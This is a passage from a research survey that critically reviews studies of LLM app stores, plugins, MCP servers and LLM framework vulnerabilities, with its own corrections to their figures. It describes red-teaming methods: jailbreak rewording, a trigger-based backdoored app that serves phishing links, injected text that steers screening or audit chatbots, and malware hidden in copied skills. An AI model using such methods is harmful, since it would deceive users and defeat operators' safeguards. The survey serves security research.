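The highest estimate of copying is for agent skills. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Nankai University in Tianjin, found that 66.8 percent of 137,470 skills had at least one near-copy. Exact duplicates made up 14.6 percent. The skills had different authors in 95.3 percent of the matching pairs.

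The exact-duplicate figure is reliable, but the larger one depends on a detector whose 98 percent precision was measured on a test set with as many copies as non-copies. In the registry, the detector scored about 5 billion pairs and flagged 1.06 million. One false alarm in every 10,000 comparisons would produce 500,000 wrong pairs, nearly half of those flagged. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that precision may differ in real use. Their largest cluster contains 61,651 skills, or 45 percent of the collection. These skills must be linked by a long chain of partial resemblances rather than all being copies of one skill.

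### Which came first

To remove a clone, a store needs to know which app is the original. HUST's name search treats the popular app as the target, but a copy can become more popular than its source. Xie and colleagues found two apps by different creators with nearly identical instructions, one with 13 million conversations and the other with 4.2 million, and could say only that one might have copied the other. They don't report using creation dates, which would help but would not settle every case, because a developer may publish an app first on another store.

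GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, records copies of code made with its "fork" function, and Zhu and colleagues used these records to build part of their test set. They point out that similarity alone does not show who copied whom.

The older of two matching listings can also be the less safe one. Li and Gao found 304 server listings that pointed to GitHub accounts whose owners had since changed their account names, which left the old names free for anyone to claim. In 139 of these cases, a server of the same name was also listed under the new account, so a rule that kept the oldest listing would keep the one an attacker could take over.

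Removing everything that resembles a malicious item would be worse. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills that installed a password-stealing program. Most near-copies of these skills contained the same legitimate text without the harmful command, and only three links in the network of copies connected two skills that both had it. The attackers had evidently added the command to ordinary skills, so a similarity search that starts from the malware finds mostly harmless versions.

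## Checking the outside services and plugins that apps use

An app can be original and have harmless instructions but still send what its users type to a company they have never heard of. Only 3 percent of the GPT Store apps that HUST checked had an Action, which connects an app to an outside service. Every Action comes with a machine-readable schema, so researchers can see which kinds of data the service is set up to receive, but not what it does with them.

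### How user data reaches a service

A call to an Action works much like a tool call in MCP, with OpenAI's system as the host. According to Wei and Xue, the model uses the schema's descriptions to determine whether a request, such as one for a mind map, needs the service. It then converts the user's words into the structured input the service requires.

The schema follows OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web services. Wei and Xue give a sample schema for an invented service that manages users and posts. Its `createUser` operation has a one-line description, a note that the call must include data, and a list of properties, including the user's unique identifier. Researchers treat the names and descriptions of such properties as evidence of what the service collects.

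ChatGPT asks for consent before it contacts an outside service, but Wei and Xue observe that users usually don't know which data the service will receive or why. *Opening A Pandora's Box* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a study from Purdue University in the United States, tested custom GPTs shortly before the GPT Store opened and found that the chat window displayed only the service's domain. A GPT could therefore show "Talking to github.com" while it fetched a page that an attacker had put on GitHub. Some Actions also log in to the user's account with another company, where they can read or change things such as calendar entries.

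### Comparing schemas with privacy policies

Hou and colleagues collected 5,767 Action schemas from 5,498 GPT Store apps. Their check had three steps:

1. A program extracted the types of data in each schema and grouped different wordings of the same type.
2. It matched these against 32 types that the group considers sensitive, such as email addresses, location, payment records and documents. The group based its list on the app stores' privacy policies and on classifications used for phone apps.
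3. Polisis, an existing tool that reads privacy policies automatically, extracted the types of data that the policies declare.

An Action over-collects when its schema includes a type of sensitive data that the privacy policy does not declare. The group reports that 1,688 Actions, or 29.27 percent, did so. It also found 1,366 apps that collected sensitive data against their privacy policies, which is a quarter of the apps with Actions and 0.7 percent of the 182,697 apps that HUST checked for Actions.

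The most common types of sensitive data were documents (349 Actions), country (322), email address (215), and latitude and city (203 each). Only three Actions had a field for credit card numbers, two for health records and none for bank accounts.

Hou and colleagues conclude that over-collection is mostly a problem of obscure Actions. Of the ten Actions that over-collected the most data types, nine appeared in three apps or fewer, and the tenth, from the service WebPilot, appeared in 22. The most widely used Actions over-collected no more than three types each. These figures don't show that popular Actions over-collect less often, and a popular Action that takes two undeclared types from many users could matter more than an obscure one that takes nine.

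The group also found that developers are careless about privacy policies. Apps that used an Action called "Get weather data" linked to 20 different policies. This could happen if 20 developers each reused the same sample Action and added their own link.

### What a field in a schema proves

A schema lists the data a service can receive, but the model may never fill a given field, because many fields are optional and the content has to come from the conversation. For example, a hotel service with a phone number field receives no number if the user never mentions one. Outsiders have to work from the schema because only the service's owner sees the requests that arrive.

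Matching words in a schema can also confuse what a service collects with what it provides. In HUST's results, an Action for the US National Park Service has nine over-collected types, the most of any, including video, audio, purchase and passport. The Park Service publishes information about parks, so it probably offers the video and audio to visitors. The passport is probably the booklet in which visitors collect a stamp from each park. PubMed, a public database of medical articles, has the second most. Location fields make up 43 percent of all the type counts, and a weather or travel service needs them to work.

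Checking against a list of sensitive field names misses data sent in free text, such as medical history or bank details in a field called "query". HUST found a field for conversation history in only 14 Actions. Wei and Xue found that 738 of 1,568 GPTs with outside services (47 percent) passed on the user's query. OpenAI forbids Actions from collecting payment card details, but a user can type them into a question that the model then forwards.

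Hou and colleagues also leave unclear which policy they compared with each schema. They describe their method as an analysis of the app stores' policies, but in their results they refer to the app's own policy. If they used the stores' policies, they may have judged a weather company by OpenAI's policy, which would be a poor standard. The total of 1,688 also appears under a table that seems to count how many Actions collect each sensitive data type, declared or not. If so, either no policy declared any of the sensitive data that its Action collected, or the comparison had no effect on the total. The group reports error rates for its other detectors but not for this step.

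Even a perfect comparison would measure only whether a service declares its data collection. Wei and Xue asked whether the app needed the data. They used Llama 3 8B to decide, from each GPT's instructions and schema, which types of data its functions required, and counted collection as unwanted when the schema requested other types. Their formula, as printed, would also flag an app that collects exactly what it needs, presumably by mistake. Their example of unwanted collection is an astrology GPT that requests an email address along with the user's birthday.

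They found eight GPTs that met this standard, or 0.5 percent of those with outside services. An honest weather service with a badly written privacy policy would count as over-collecting in HUST's study but not in theirs. The gap between 29 percent and 0.5 percent therefore probably comes more from what each study counted than from the apps themselves, though the two studies also used different samples.

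Who receives the data may matter more than the number of fields. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) found that advertising and marketing was the second most common function among the widespread third-party Actions. AdIntelli, an advertising Action, was in 3.5 percent of the GPTs that had Actions. A company present in many GPTs can track people across them, and checking one schema at a time won't reveal this. The same study found two Actions that could load other Actions while running, so their schemas did not describe every service they might contact.

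### Plugins on Coze and AgentBuilder

 

None of these figures covers a Chinese platform. Hou and colleagues could not measure over-collection on Coze because, in 2024, the platform let developers add third-party plugins from its plugin store without supplying the third party's privacy policy, and HUST's dataset contains no plugin schemas from Coze. Coze's absence from the results is not evidence that its plugins collect less data.

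Outside services are probably more common on Coze than on the GPT Store. Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua found that 72 percent of Coze apps had at least one plugin, knowledge base or workflow, but they don't report how many had plugins.

On Baidu's AgentBuilder, the Tsinghua team found apps with unrelated plugins, such as a divorce counseling app with the Baidu Maps plugin. The team traced this to the platform, which attaches some plugins by default, and thinks developers forgot to remove them. The team found 258 apps with the Baidu Maps plugin, read their names and descriptions, and judged that 117 (45 percent) had no use for it.

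The 117 apps are about 1 percent of the apps whose settings seem to have been public. Baidu can't have left the plugin on every app, since 7,458 apps had no plugins. Either most developers removed it or the platform added it only to certain apps, and Zhang and colleagues don't say which.

An unneeded plugin does nothing until the model calls it. If someone seeking a divorce lawyer mentioned a street address, the model could call the plugin and pass the address on, and the developer might not know that the app could do this. Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit such forgotten plugins but report no case of this happening. Default plugins also widen the range of tasks an app will carry out.

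### ChatGPT's first plugins

In 2023, OpenAI used "plugin" to mean a web service that ChatGPT could call, much as custom GPTs later called Actions. *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a study from the University of Queensland in Australia and the Technical University of Munich, tested how well these services were protected, which HUST's schema check did not attempt. The researchers collected 1,038 plugins by monitoring the plugin store from November 2023, when it stopped accepting new plugins, until it closed in April 2024.

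Each plugin had a configuration file at a standard web address, with its name, description, login settings and the location of its service. OpenAI's rules kept some of this from users, but the researchers could open the file for 368 plugins, or 35 percent. They describe these plugins as at risk of leaking developers' credentials, though most of the files held no usable key.

They then sent requests directly to the services of 332 plugins, without going through ChatGPT, and noted which ones returned real data.

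| Login that the plugin required | Plugins tested | Answered an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None of its own | 228 | 141 (62%) |
| Its own login or key | 104 | 32 (31%) |
| Total | 332 | 173 (52%) |

Yan and colleagues classify all 173 services as having broken access control because they were meant only for OpenAI. This is harsh on the 141 that required no login. A weather service, for example, has little to protect, although a stranger could overload it or use it at the developer's expense. The other 32 cases are more serious, since 24 services did not enforce their own login requirement and 8 accepted a key that the researchers had found in the configuration file.

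The 52 percent is a share of the plugins tested, whose configuration files the researchers could read. The 173 flawed plugins make up 17 percent of the whole store. That is a minimum, since plugins with hidden configuration files may have had the same flaw.

The links to legal documents were also broken for 271 plugins, and for another 118 they led to pages with no legal content. Only 116 led to a privacy policy, though some of the 391 terms of service pages may also have covered privacy. HUST's method would have had little to analyze here.

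For 69 plugins, the name, description or legal link shown to users differed from the one in the configuration file. Some developers probably forgot an update. A developer could also benefit from a mismatch, because ChatGPT used the description in the file to decide when to call the plugin, and users could not normally see it.

OpenAI acknowledged the findings but said that fixing the problems was outside its scope. When the researchers repeated the tests on April 9, 2024, the store's last day, 37 percent of the open services without a login and 29 percent of those with one had stopped responding to outsiders. Five of the eight leaked keys still worked.

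### Flaws in the software beneath the apps

Companies that don't want to rely on Coze or OpenAI can run LLM apps on their own servers with open-source programs. In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025), Wang, Zhao and colleagues from HUST and the 360 AI Security Lab examined known flaws in such programs. They chose popular, actively maintained projects on GitHub and searched vulnerability databases, a bug bounty site and security companies' reports for flaws disclosed since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

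Two researchers separately labeled each of 597 reports, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement, corrected for chance using Cohen's kappa, was 0.65 out of 1 in a trial round and 0.91 after they clarified the rules. They kept 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects.

Most of the flaws, 431 or 81.5 percent, were of types that long predate language models:

- 121 allowed an attacker to reach files outside the folder that a program was supposed to use.
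- 91 allowed an attacker to slip in text that a program would run as code or commands.
- 76 came from faulty checks on who may do what.

The other 98 flaws (18.5 percent) were specific to LLM software, according to Wang and colleagues. The largest group, 28 flaws, involved model files in formats that can run code when a program opens them. Another 24 arose because a program trusted the model's output. The boundary between old and new flaws is debatable, because the 98 include 16 flaws in platforms for managing models and prompts. The researchers trace those 16 to traditional forms of attack, and without them the share falls to 15.5 percent.

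The counts also depend on where people look for bugs. The bounty site, huntr, supplied 348 of the 529 vulnerabilities. Half of the flaws were in the application layer, which includes chat interfaces and agent frameworks, but this partly reflects which projects attracted bug hunters. Only four flaws were in plugin and tool-calling projects, but the dataset covered only three such projects, so the low number is not evidence that tools are safe, and MCP server code needs a separate audit.

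Wang and colleagues then searched the open internet for running copies of these programs. They identified each program by a distinctive feature of its web page, such as the line "Ollama is running", and got its version number from the server where possible. Of 63,243 publicly reachable services, 45.6 percent had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Three programs accounted for more than 90 percent of the affected services.

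| Program | What it does | Services reached | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI | Chat interface for models | 15,873 | 12,097 (76%) |
| Ollama | Runs models on one's own computer | 8,103 | 5,534 (68%) |
| Dify | Builds LLM apps | 16,077 | 8,809 (55%) |
| All others | | about 23,200 | about 2,400 (10%) |

Of the three, Dify is the most similar to Coze and AgentBuilder, since people use it to assemble apps from instructions, documents and tools. Its rate can't be compared with any rate for Coze, because Coze's operator updates the software for everyone at once, while each Dify server stays on its old version until its owner installs a new one.

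The results are best read as a count of outdated software, because a server with a vulnerable version may have other protections and nobody tried to break into the servers counted. The count covers only known flaws, so a program that few people have examined will look safe. The sample excludes companies' internal servers, which outsiders can't reach.

The most serious flaws allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's server. LLM frameworks, the libraries that developers use to connect a model to data and tools, are prone to this because some of them have the model write code and then run it. A user who can influence what the model writes can therefore influence what the server does. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which the framework LlamaIndex ran Python code from the model without checking or isolating it, which put any public chatbot built on that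 feature at risk. They found 11 flaws of this general kind, and 5 more in which the model's output could tamper with a database query.

An early study summarized in *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) found 13 vulnerabilities, 12 of them allowing remote code execution, in six frameworks. The researchers also tested 51 apps and found 17 vulnerable, 16 of them to remote code execution. The usual remedies are to run code in an isolated environment and to treat the model's output as untrusted input.

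Later work supports HUST's finding that most flaws are of familiar types. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined GitHub's security advisories and found that code injection, command injection and unsafe loading of stored data were the most common. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) instead sorts flaws in LLM systems into their own categories, and collects 116 such flaws to test how well language models can repair the code.

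The agreement between the HUST study and the GitHub study is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use a standard list of weaknesses written for ordinary software. An advisory labeled "code injection" correctly identifies the defect, but the label is the same whether an attacker wrote the harmful code or got a model to write it.

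## Testing what live apps will do, including on Coze and Baidu AgentBuilder

An app's instructions and schemas are evidence of what its developer set it up to do, but its behavior also depends on the underlying model. The only way to know what it will do is to send it messages. Platforms limit how many messages an account can send, so every team has had to test only a small part of a store. HUST chose apps whose text already looked suspicious, and the Tsinghua team chose the most popular ones.

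### HUST's tests of suspicious apps

Hou and colleagues searched the 31,494 apps that at least one of their text detectors had flagged for 232 keywords, and talked only to the apps that matched. The keywords related to five harmful tasks: writing malware, writing phishing messages, stealing data, overloading a server until it fails (a denial-of-service attack), and spreading disinformation.

The team wrote five requests for each task in ordinary language and did not try to get around the model's safeguards. One request asked for a phishing email pretending to be from a company's IT department. Others asked for an example, to see whether an app presented as a cyber defense expert would also supply the attack. If an app refused, the team asked again, up to three times in all.

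They scored the replies from 0 to 1 on five measures:

- **Correct response rate:** how often the app produced what the request asked for.
- **Format compliance:** whether code followed the style conventions of its language, or whether an email or post was laid out like a real one.
- **Code correctness:** whether automatic checkers found errors in the code.
- **Content authenticity:** how believable the phishing and disinformation seemed to three volunteers who did not know the purpose of the test.
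- **Malicious effect:** whether the output worked in a closed environment, such as an isolated machine for malware or the team's own accounts for phishing.

The response rate seems to be the share of attempts, not requests, that succeed. An app that answers four requests correctly on the first try and refuses the fifth three times would score 0.57 (4 correct responses in 7 attempts), a score that recurs in the paper's results. An app can therefore get a middling score despite doing most of what the team asked.

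Malicious effect is the most informative measure. Format compliance matters least, because malware can run even if it breaks a style guide. Hou and colleagues give no minimum score for confirming an app, but they publish the scores of ten randomly chosen confirmed apps. All ten produced working output in at least one of the five tasks.

| Task | Apps confirmed | Share of the 31,494 |
|---|---|---|
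| Malware | 198 | 0.63% |
| Denial of service | 172 | 0.55% |
| Disinformation | 171 | 0.54% |
| Data theft | 47 | 0.15% |
| Phishing | 28 | 0.09% |
| Total | 616 | 1.96% |

The five counts add up to 616, although an app could succeed at more than one task. All ten randomly chosen apps wrote at least one phishing message, which would be almost impossible if only 28 of the 616 could do so. The team probably listed each app under a single main task, so the table isn't a reliable count of the apps that can write phishing emails.

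The 1.96 percent is also calculated as if every app the team never prompted had passed. Most apps with private instructions never entered the pool, and Hou and colleagues show one such app, on FlowGPT, writing malicious code on request, so the 616 is a minimum.

The results by store are 1.65 percent for the GPT Store, 1.87 percent for FlowGPT, 2.60 percent for Poe and 3.68 percent for Character.AI. These are probably shares of each store's suspicious apps. They can't be shares of the apps with readable instructions, since that would imply more than 1,000 confirmed apps. If they are shares of suspicious apps, a suspicious app on the GPT Store was about as likely to comply as one on FlowGPT, even though suspicious apps were far more common on FlowGPT.

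### Whether the 616 apps have backdoors

Hou and colleagues define apps with backdoors as ones "intentionally designed" with weaknesses that attackers can exploit, but their tests could not detect intent. The 616 could easily include a coding assistant whose developer never thought about malware.

The team built two apps with backdoors as an experiment, TaskMaster on the GPT Store and NoteMaster on FlowGPT. Both looked harmless but gave phishing addresses to a user who typed the right trigger. The live tests would probably have missed these backdoors, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger can only guess at it.

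"Apps that complied with harmful requests" would be a more accurate name. It also leaves open whether the fault lies in the app or in the model it runs on.

### What the bare model would have answered

Hou and colleagues argue that because they used ordinary requests, the failures come from the apps and not from someone defeating the model's safeguards. But they don't report sending the same requests to the underlying models without the apps, which they would need to do to support this claim. A model without an app might well write the fake IT email too, since companies use such emails to train their staff.

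Shen and colleagues, the German team that had found 2,051 rule-breaking GPTs, made this comparison for one question. One GPT had a sample question about how to cross borders without legal permission. The team put it to that GPT and to OpenAI's ordinary GPT-4o, and the question got past the safeguards only in the GPT. They then extracted the GPT's instructions and found a jailbreak prompt, which is much better evidence of the developer's intent than compliance alone. They recommend that store operators put a fixed set of forbidden questions to suspicious apps and compare the answers with the original model's.

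Their larger test had no such comparison. A browser extension clicked on the sample questions of the 1,314 rule-breaking GPTs that listed them and recorded 4,579 conversations. Sending one message to every GPT in the store would have taken four to six years, even with four paid accounts. In conversations that used no tools, the GPTs answered 84 percent of the questions about malware and 77 percent of those about illegal activity, but only 59 percent of those about fraud and 46 percent of those involving hate speech. The developers had written these questions to show what their apps could do, so many of these GPTs failed to deliver what they advertised.

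Shen and colleagues also report that GPTs that called an outside service were more likely to answer. For illegal activity, the answer rate rose from 77.19 to 100 percent, but only 49 conversations across all subjects relied on an outside service alone. For economic harm, GPTs that called an outside service answered less often than those that used no tools, partly because connections failed.

A team at Macquarie University compared apps and models on a much larger scale in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*. The team sent the same prompts, written to get around safeguards, to 14,904 randomly chosen GPTs and eight of OpenAI's own models. The models were generally harder to misuse, but they also failed some of the tests, including the one on malware.

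Of the GPTs, 91.22 percent produced phishing content and 31.36 percent failed all seven kinds of test. The most popular GPTs did little better than the least popular. Depending on the test, 0.63 to 99.25 percent of the most popular third failed, compared with 1.87 to 98.19 percent of the least popular third.

The gap between Macquarie's 91 percent and HUST's 28 phishing apps comes mostly from method. The Macquarie team sent adversarial prompts to a random sample of GPTs, while HUST sent plain requests to apps that matched certain keywords and then seems to have listed each app under one task. Because about nine in ten GPTs failed the Macquarie test, a failure is very weak evidence about any one developer.

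### The capability space

Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua asked whether an app keeps to the job its developer gave it, a broader question than whether it will help with a crime. They presented the work in February 2026 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a leading security conference.

Their starting point is a difference between LLM apps and ordinary software. The developer of an ordinary program writes every function, so a currency converter can't write poems. An LLM app starts with everything the model can do, and much of the developer's work is to restrict it. Zhang and colleagues call the part that the developer means to leave available the app's capability space, and define it by two conditions:

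P_M((aᵢ, tᵢ) | C) > 0 for inputs aᵢ in A and tasks tᵢ in T

P_M((aⱼ, tⱼ) | C) → 0 for every task tⱼ not in T

*M* is the underlying model, *C* is the set of constraints the developer has added, *T* is the set of tasks the app is for, and *A* is the set of inputs. *P* is the probability that the app completes a task given an input. The first condition means that the app can do its own job. The second means that its chance of doing anything else is zero and that it treats other requests as outside its scope. For a homework tutor, *T* would include algebra problems but not tax returns.

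This describes an ideal app. A model's output is partly random, so instructions written in prose can make an off-topic answer unlikely but can't rule it out. A harder problem is that *T* exists only in the developer's mind. Outsiders have to infer it from the app's name, description and category, and if the developer set no limits, there may be no boundary to cross.

The team distinguishes three ways the boundary can fail. In a *capability downgrade*, someone's input makes the app do its job badly. In the team's example, a cryptocurrency business uses a chatbot to audit its employees' transactions, and a dishonest employee words an entry so that the chatbot approves a theft. Nothing in the entry breaks the model's safety rules, and the app stays on topic.

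In a *capability upgrade*, the app does the job of a different kind of app. Early in 2025 the Chinese social network Rednote added a translation feature for Americans arriving from TikTok, and users soon got it to do other tasks. In a *capability jailbreak*, the app will do anything, including harmful things that the model's own safeguards should prevent. In all three cases the attacker has only an ordinary user's access and can't change the app's instructions.

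### How the Tsinghua team tested 199 apps

The team selected the 50 most used apps on each of the GPT Store, Coze, AgentBuilder and Poe from the listings it had already collected. One AgentBuilder app disappeared before the test, which left 199.

To test for upgrades, Zhang and colleagues sent each app tasks from the other categories in their 20-category scheme. They took five tasks per category from the sample questions that apps show to new users. They also had GPT-4o invent tasks outside the abilities of real apps, such as a coding job for a weather app, and kept five per category. They asked ten general questions, such as how many seasons there are in a year, to check whether an app would answer anything outside its subject.

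They counted an app as affected if it could do tasks from at least 15 categories. Their own definition requires only one task from another category, but they set the threshold higher because some categories overlap, such as education and research.

For jailbreaks, they first sent the apps malicious questions in plain form, then versions reworded with published techniques. They repeated a refused question up to three times and counted an app as vulnerable if it completed at least one malicious task. This is looser than the definition, which requires that an attacker can get the app to do any task they choose. An app could therefore count as vulnerable and still refuse most harmful requests.

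A language model, again GPT-4o, judged whether each reply addressed the question and whether it was a refusal, and rated its accuracy from 0 to 10. Three volunteers reviewed 300 of these judgments and found 283 (94.33 percent) correct. They were checking the model's decisions, which tends to produce more agreement than labeling the replies from scratch. Most of the errors involved images. The judge could read only text and sometimes accepted a description of a picture when the task was to make one.

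### Results by platform

| Platform | Apps tested | Did a malicious task, plain request | Did a malicious task, reworded request | Did tasks from 15 or more categories | Answered general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coze | 50 | 13 | 47 | 35 | 46 |
| AgentBuilder | 49 | 0 | 47 | 33 | 42 |
| GPT Store | 50 | 0 | 46 | 49 | 50 |
| Poe | 50 | 4 | 38 | 27 | 34 |
| All four | 199 | 17 (9%) | 178 (89%) | 144 (72%) | 172 (86%) |

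These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text swaps two of them, reporting 33 apps with broad abilities on Poe and 27 on AgentBuilder. The table is probably right, because only 34 Poe apps answered the general questions, and the team found that apps that didn't answer them rarely did anything else outside their subject. For the text to be right, nearly all of those 34 would have had to handle 15 categories.

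In the tests, 178 apps (89.45 percent) did something malicious. The paper's abstract wrongly gives this as the number that either did tasks from many categories or did something malicious. On the GPT Store, 49 apps did tasks from many categories and only 46 completed a malicious task, so at least three did the first but not the second. The combined total must therefore be at least 181.

**Off-topic tasks.** The GPT Store's near-perfect score partly reflects features that OpenAI supplied. GPTs come with web search and image generation switched on, so a GPT for any purpose could report the weather or draw a picture. The models on Coze and AgentBuilder could not make images, and apps there needed a plugin to look up current information. Only 3 of the Coze apps and 14 of the AgentBuilder apps could handle weather questions.

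Another difficulty is that the team gave each app one category based on its description and counted work in other categories as going beyond its purpose. A general assistant that a classifier filed under "utilities" would wrongly appear to exceed its purpose. The 50 most popular apps on a platform are likely to include some such assistants, and the paper doesn't count them separately.

The most worrying result is that 17 apps complied with plain malicious requests. Thirteen of them were on Coze, where they were among the 50 most popular apps and so available to many people. The Tsinghua tests are better evidence about Coze than HUST's count of zero because they did not depend on reading an app's instructions, but they covered only 50 of the 187,115 Coze apps the team had collected.

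Zhang and colleagues think the developers of these 17 apps accidentally weakened the model's safeguards with rules never to turn a user away. They tested such a rule on their own apps and found that it could have this effect. The explanation is plausible, but they could not confirm it for the 17 because popular apps seldom publish their instructions.

The underlying model could also be responsible. None of the apps on the GPT Store or AgentBuilder, where every app runs on the operator's own models, complied with a plain malicious request. Coze and Poe offer models from many companies, and a weaker one may have refused less often. As with HUST's tests, sending the same questions to the bare models would have helped separate the two explanations.

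Reworded requests worked on most apps on every platform. The team describes the GPT Store as the least affected, although 46 of its 50 apps failed at least once, compared with 38 on Poe. The team seems to mean that fewer of the reworded requests succeeded on each GPT, since 60 percent of the GPTs failed on only one prompt, which was the same for all of them. That uniformity suggests that the prompt exposed a weakness in OpenAI's model, which the apps built on it inherited.

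Poe's figure is probably lower because some of its apps only make images, so they can't write malware even if their developers gave little thought to security. One of them returned a picture whatever the team typed.

### Why some apps kept to their subject

The 27 apps that did not answer the general questions fall into three groups. Some checked whether a message was on topic. For example, one Coze app responded only to questions about self-driving tours. Others followed a fixed sequence, such as an IQ test with ten set questions. The rest required or produced a particular format, usually images.

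Fixed sequences and formats are hard to bypass because ordinary software enforces them. Topic checks by the model are weaker because users can phrase off-topic requests to look relevant. Zhang and colleagues found apps that had such a check and still did tasks from many categories. But few developers can protect an app with a fixed format. A tutor or customer service agent has to accept free text, so only the model and its instructions determine what counts as on topic.

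### Downgrade, tested on models instead of apps

The team tested capability downgrade on six open models in simulated versions of 28 kinds of app, not on any of the 199 apps. Those apps all do different jobs, so a downgrade test would need separate questions and correct answers for each one. The researchers also had no access to companies' internal systems, such as the auditing chatbot.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 2,790 pairs of inputs. Each pair consisted of a normal case that a model could handle correctly and the same case with misleading material added. In one pair, a résumé that should have failed a screening contained extra text that steered the model toward recommending the candidate. In their conference slides, they describe two kinds of addition: text that a human reader can't see, and irrelevant material that may distract the model without changing the task.

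| Model | Wrong answers after the addition | Share of the 2,790 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 668 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 707 | 25.3% |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 723 | 25.9% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 814 | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 981 | 35.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 993 | 35.6% |

These are small models that people can run on their own computers. The GPT Store, Coze and AgentBuilder mostly ran their apps on their operators' larger models, so the table is a poor guide to how often apps on those platforms would fail. The shares also combine failures caused by deliberate manipulation with failures caused by irrelevant text. The second kind shows that a model is unreliable but doesn't necessarily involve an attack.

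Downgrade may still be the most serious of the three risks. When a screening tool or an auditor gives a wrong answer, the people who rely on it are harmed and may never find out. It is also the one risk for which the study has no evidence from live apps.

### How good the developers' instructions are

AgentBuilder lets developers publish their settings, so Zhang and colleagues could read the instructions of 11,176 apps. They gave each set of instructions four scores from 0 to 100, for how well it described the app's goal, steps, abilities and limits, and averaged them. The averages ranged from 2.55 to 78.41, and 48.62 percent of the apps averaged under 50.

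The overall score is a rough measure. Half of the goal score, for example, is the entropy of the text, a measure of how much information it contains:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The sum runs over the *n* words of the instructions, and pᵢ is the weight of the *i*th word. If the words have roughly equal weights, H is about log *n*, so a long text scores higher than a short one whatever it says. Three volunteers reviewed 100 of the scored texts, and at least two of the three accepted the scores for 92 texts. This shows that the scores look reasonable to readers, but not that apps with higher scores work better.

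The score for limits is easier to interpret. GPT-4o mini counted the sentences on what the app should not do and rated from 1 to 5 how firmly each one required a refusal. The program then added up the ratings. The model found no such sentences in 43.41 percent of the apps, or about 4,850. Almost 20 percent of the others scored under 60 out of 100.

Even the 43.41 percent may understate the share of apps with no limit on their subject. In the paper's example, an assistant that books Yangtze cruises, the model counted one limit, of strictness 3, in a sentence telling the assistant to inform customers and suggest alternatives if tickets are sold out. That sentence doesn't restrict off-topic requests, so an app with only this kind of "limit" counts as having one although a user could ask it for anything.

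**Adding limits to an app.** To test whether better instructions help, the team picked an unrestricted app and a well-designed one from the public set. It then built two apps on each of the four platforms. One used the unrestricted app's instructions unchanged, and the other added improvements to them modeled on the well-designed app, including explicit limits. The team repeated this five times.

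On AgentBuilder, the original version did 15 of 21 types of task (the 20 categories plus general questions), and the improved version did 3. This 80 percent reduction was the largest in the experiment. The smallest was 5.3 percent, consistent with a fall from 19 types to 18. The same limits worked well with Baidu's Wenxin model on AgentBuilder but much less well with Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, on Poe. Written limits are therefore worth adding, but a developer can't know how strong they are without testing them on the model the app will use.

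This experiment and the team's earlier test of a rule against turning users away are direct evidence that instructions affect an app's behavior. Zhang and colleagues describe a positive correlation between prompt quality and robustness, but they scored one set of apps and talked to another, so they could not compare prompt quality and robustness across many apps. They also don't report whether the stricter versions turned away legitimate requests, such as a question to a cruise assistant about the weather on the Yangtze.

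### Who pays for off-topic help

Zhang and colleagues treat an app that answers off-topic questions as a security risk because an outsider can use it to access a powerful model at someone else's expense. Whether this harms anyone depends on who runs the app and how the user reaches it.

Misuse costs a company money if it pays for each reply. If thousands of people use a shop's customer service chatbot to write essays, the shop pays for the essays, and its customers may wait longer for answers. Rednote's translation feature is an example of this kind of misuse. Companies can limit the damage with ordinary measures, such as caps on the number and length of messages.

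The argument is weaker for the GPT Store. Someone who asks a recipe GPT for help with a Python script is already using ChatGPT, which would help with the script directly, and the GPT's developer doesn't pay for the reply. The GPT's users have no reason to worry about this behavior, yet 49 of the 50 GPTs count as affected. The 144 apps in that column are therefore best described as having few limits, and only some of them cost anyone money when used this way.

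Off-topic help matters more when an app gives people access to something they couldn't otherwise use. Zhang and colleagues note that apps can let people get around a model company's restrictions, such as OpenAI's limits on which regions it serves. An app connected to private documents or a company's internal tools is more dangerous, since a user who can take it off its subject may also be able to use those connections for another purpose. The Tsinghua tests covered public apps and general tasks, and did not include attempts to do this.

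## Counting MCP servers and auditing their code

Researchers have to judge a custom GPT by its text and replies, but they can search the code of many MCP servers for flaws because it is public. They can also check whether a listing contains a working server before counting it.

### A census of six registries

Guo and colleagues at Shandong University built MCPCrawler to collect the servers and clients listed in six registries. The paper describes a 14-day crawl, but its growth chart covers seven weeks, from July 26 to September 12, 2025.

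Some registries limited requests or showed CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop automated visitors. MCPCrawler spread its requests over rotating IP addresses and used a partly manual procedure for the CAPTCHAs, whereas HUST and Tsinghua had kept within the limits of the app stores they crawled. Rotating addresses and trying more search terms brought in 18 percent more entries.

One server can appear in several registries under slightly different names. The crawler compared GitHub addresses, descriptions, authors, licenses and recent activity, merged the pairs that scored high enough, and sent doubtful pairs to a person. It then applied rules to weed out entries of little value:

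- It removed placeholder projects with only a first commit (a saved change) or an empty description file.
- It removed forks, or copies of other projects, that had no changes of their own.
- It removed projects whose last change was more than 12 months old.
- It removed projects that matched a standard template.
- It flagged projects with fewer than five source files or no documentation for review.

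| Registry | Servers listed | Servers kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP.so | 16,646 | 7,223 | 43% |
| MCP Market | 14,280 | 3,765 | 26% |
| Smithery | 6,751 | 2,588 | 38% |
| PulseMCP | 6,013 | 3,576 | 59% |
| MCP Servers | 2,136 | 997 | 47% |
| Cursor Directory | 1,600 | 1,197 | 75% |
| All six, without duplicates | 16,950 | 8,060 | 48% |

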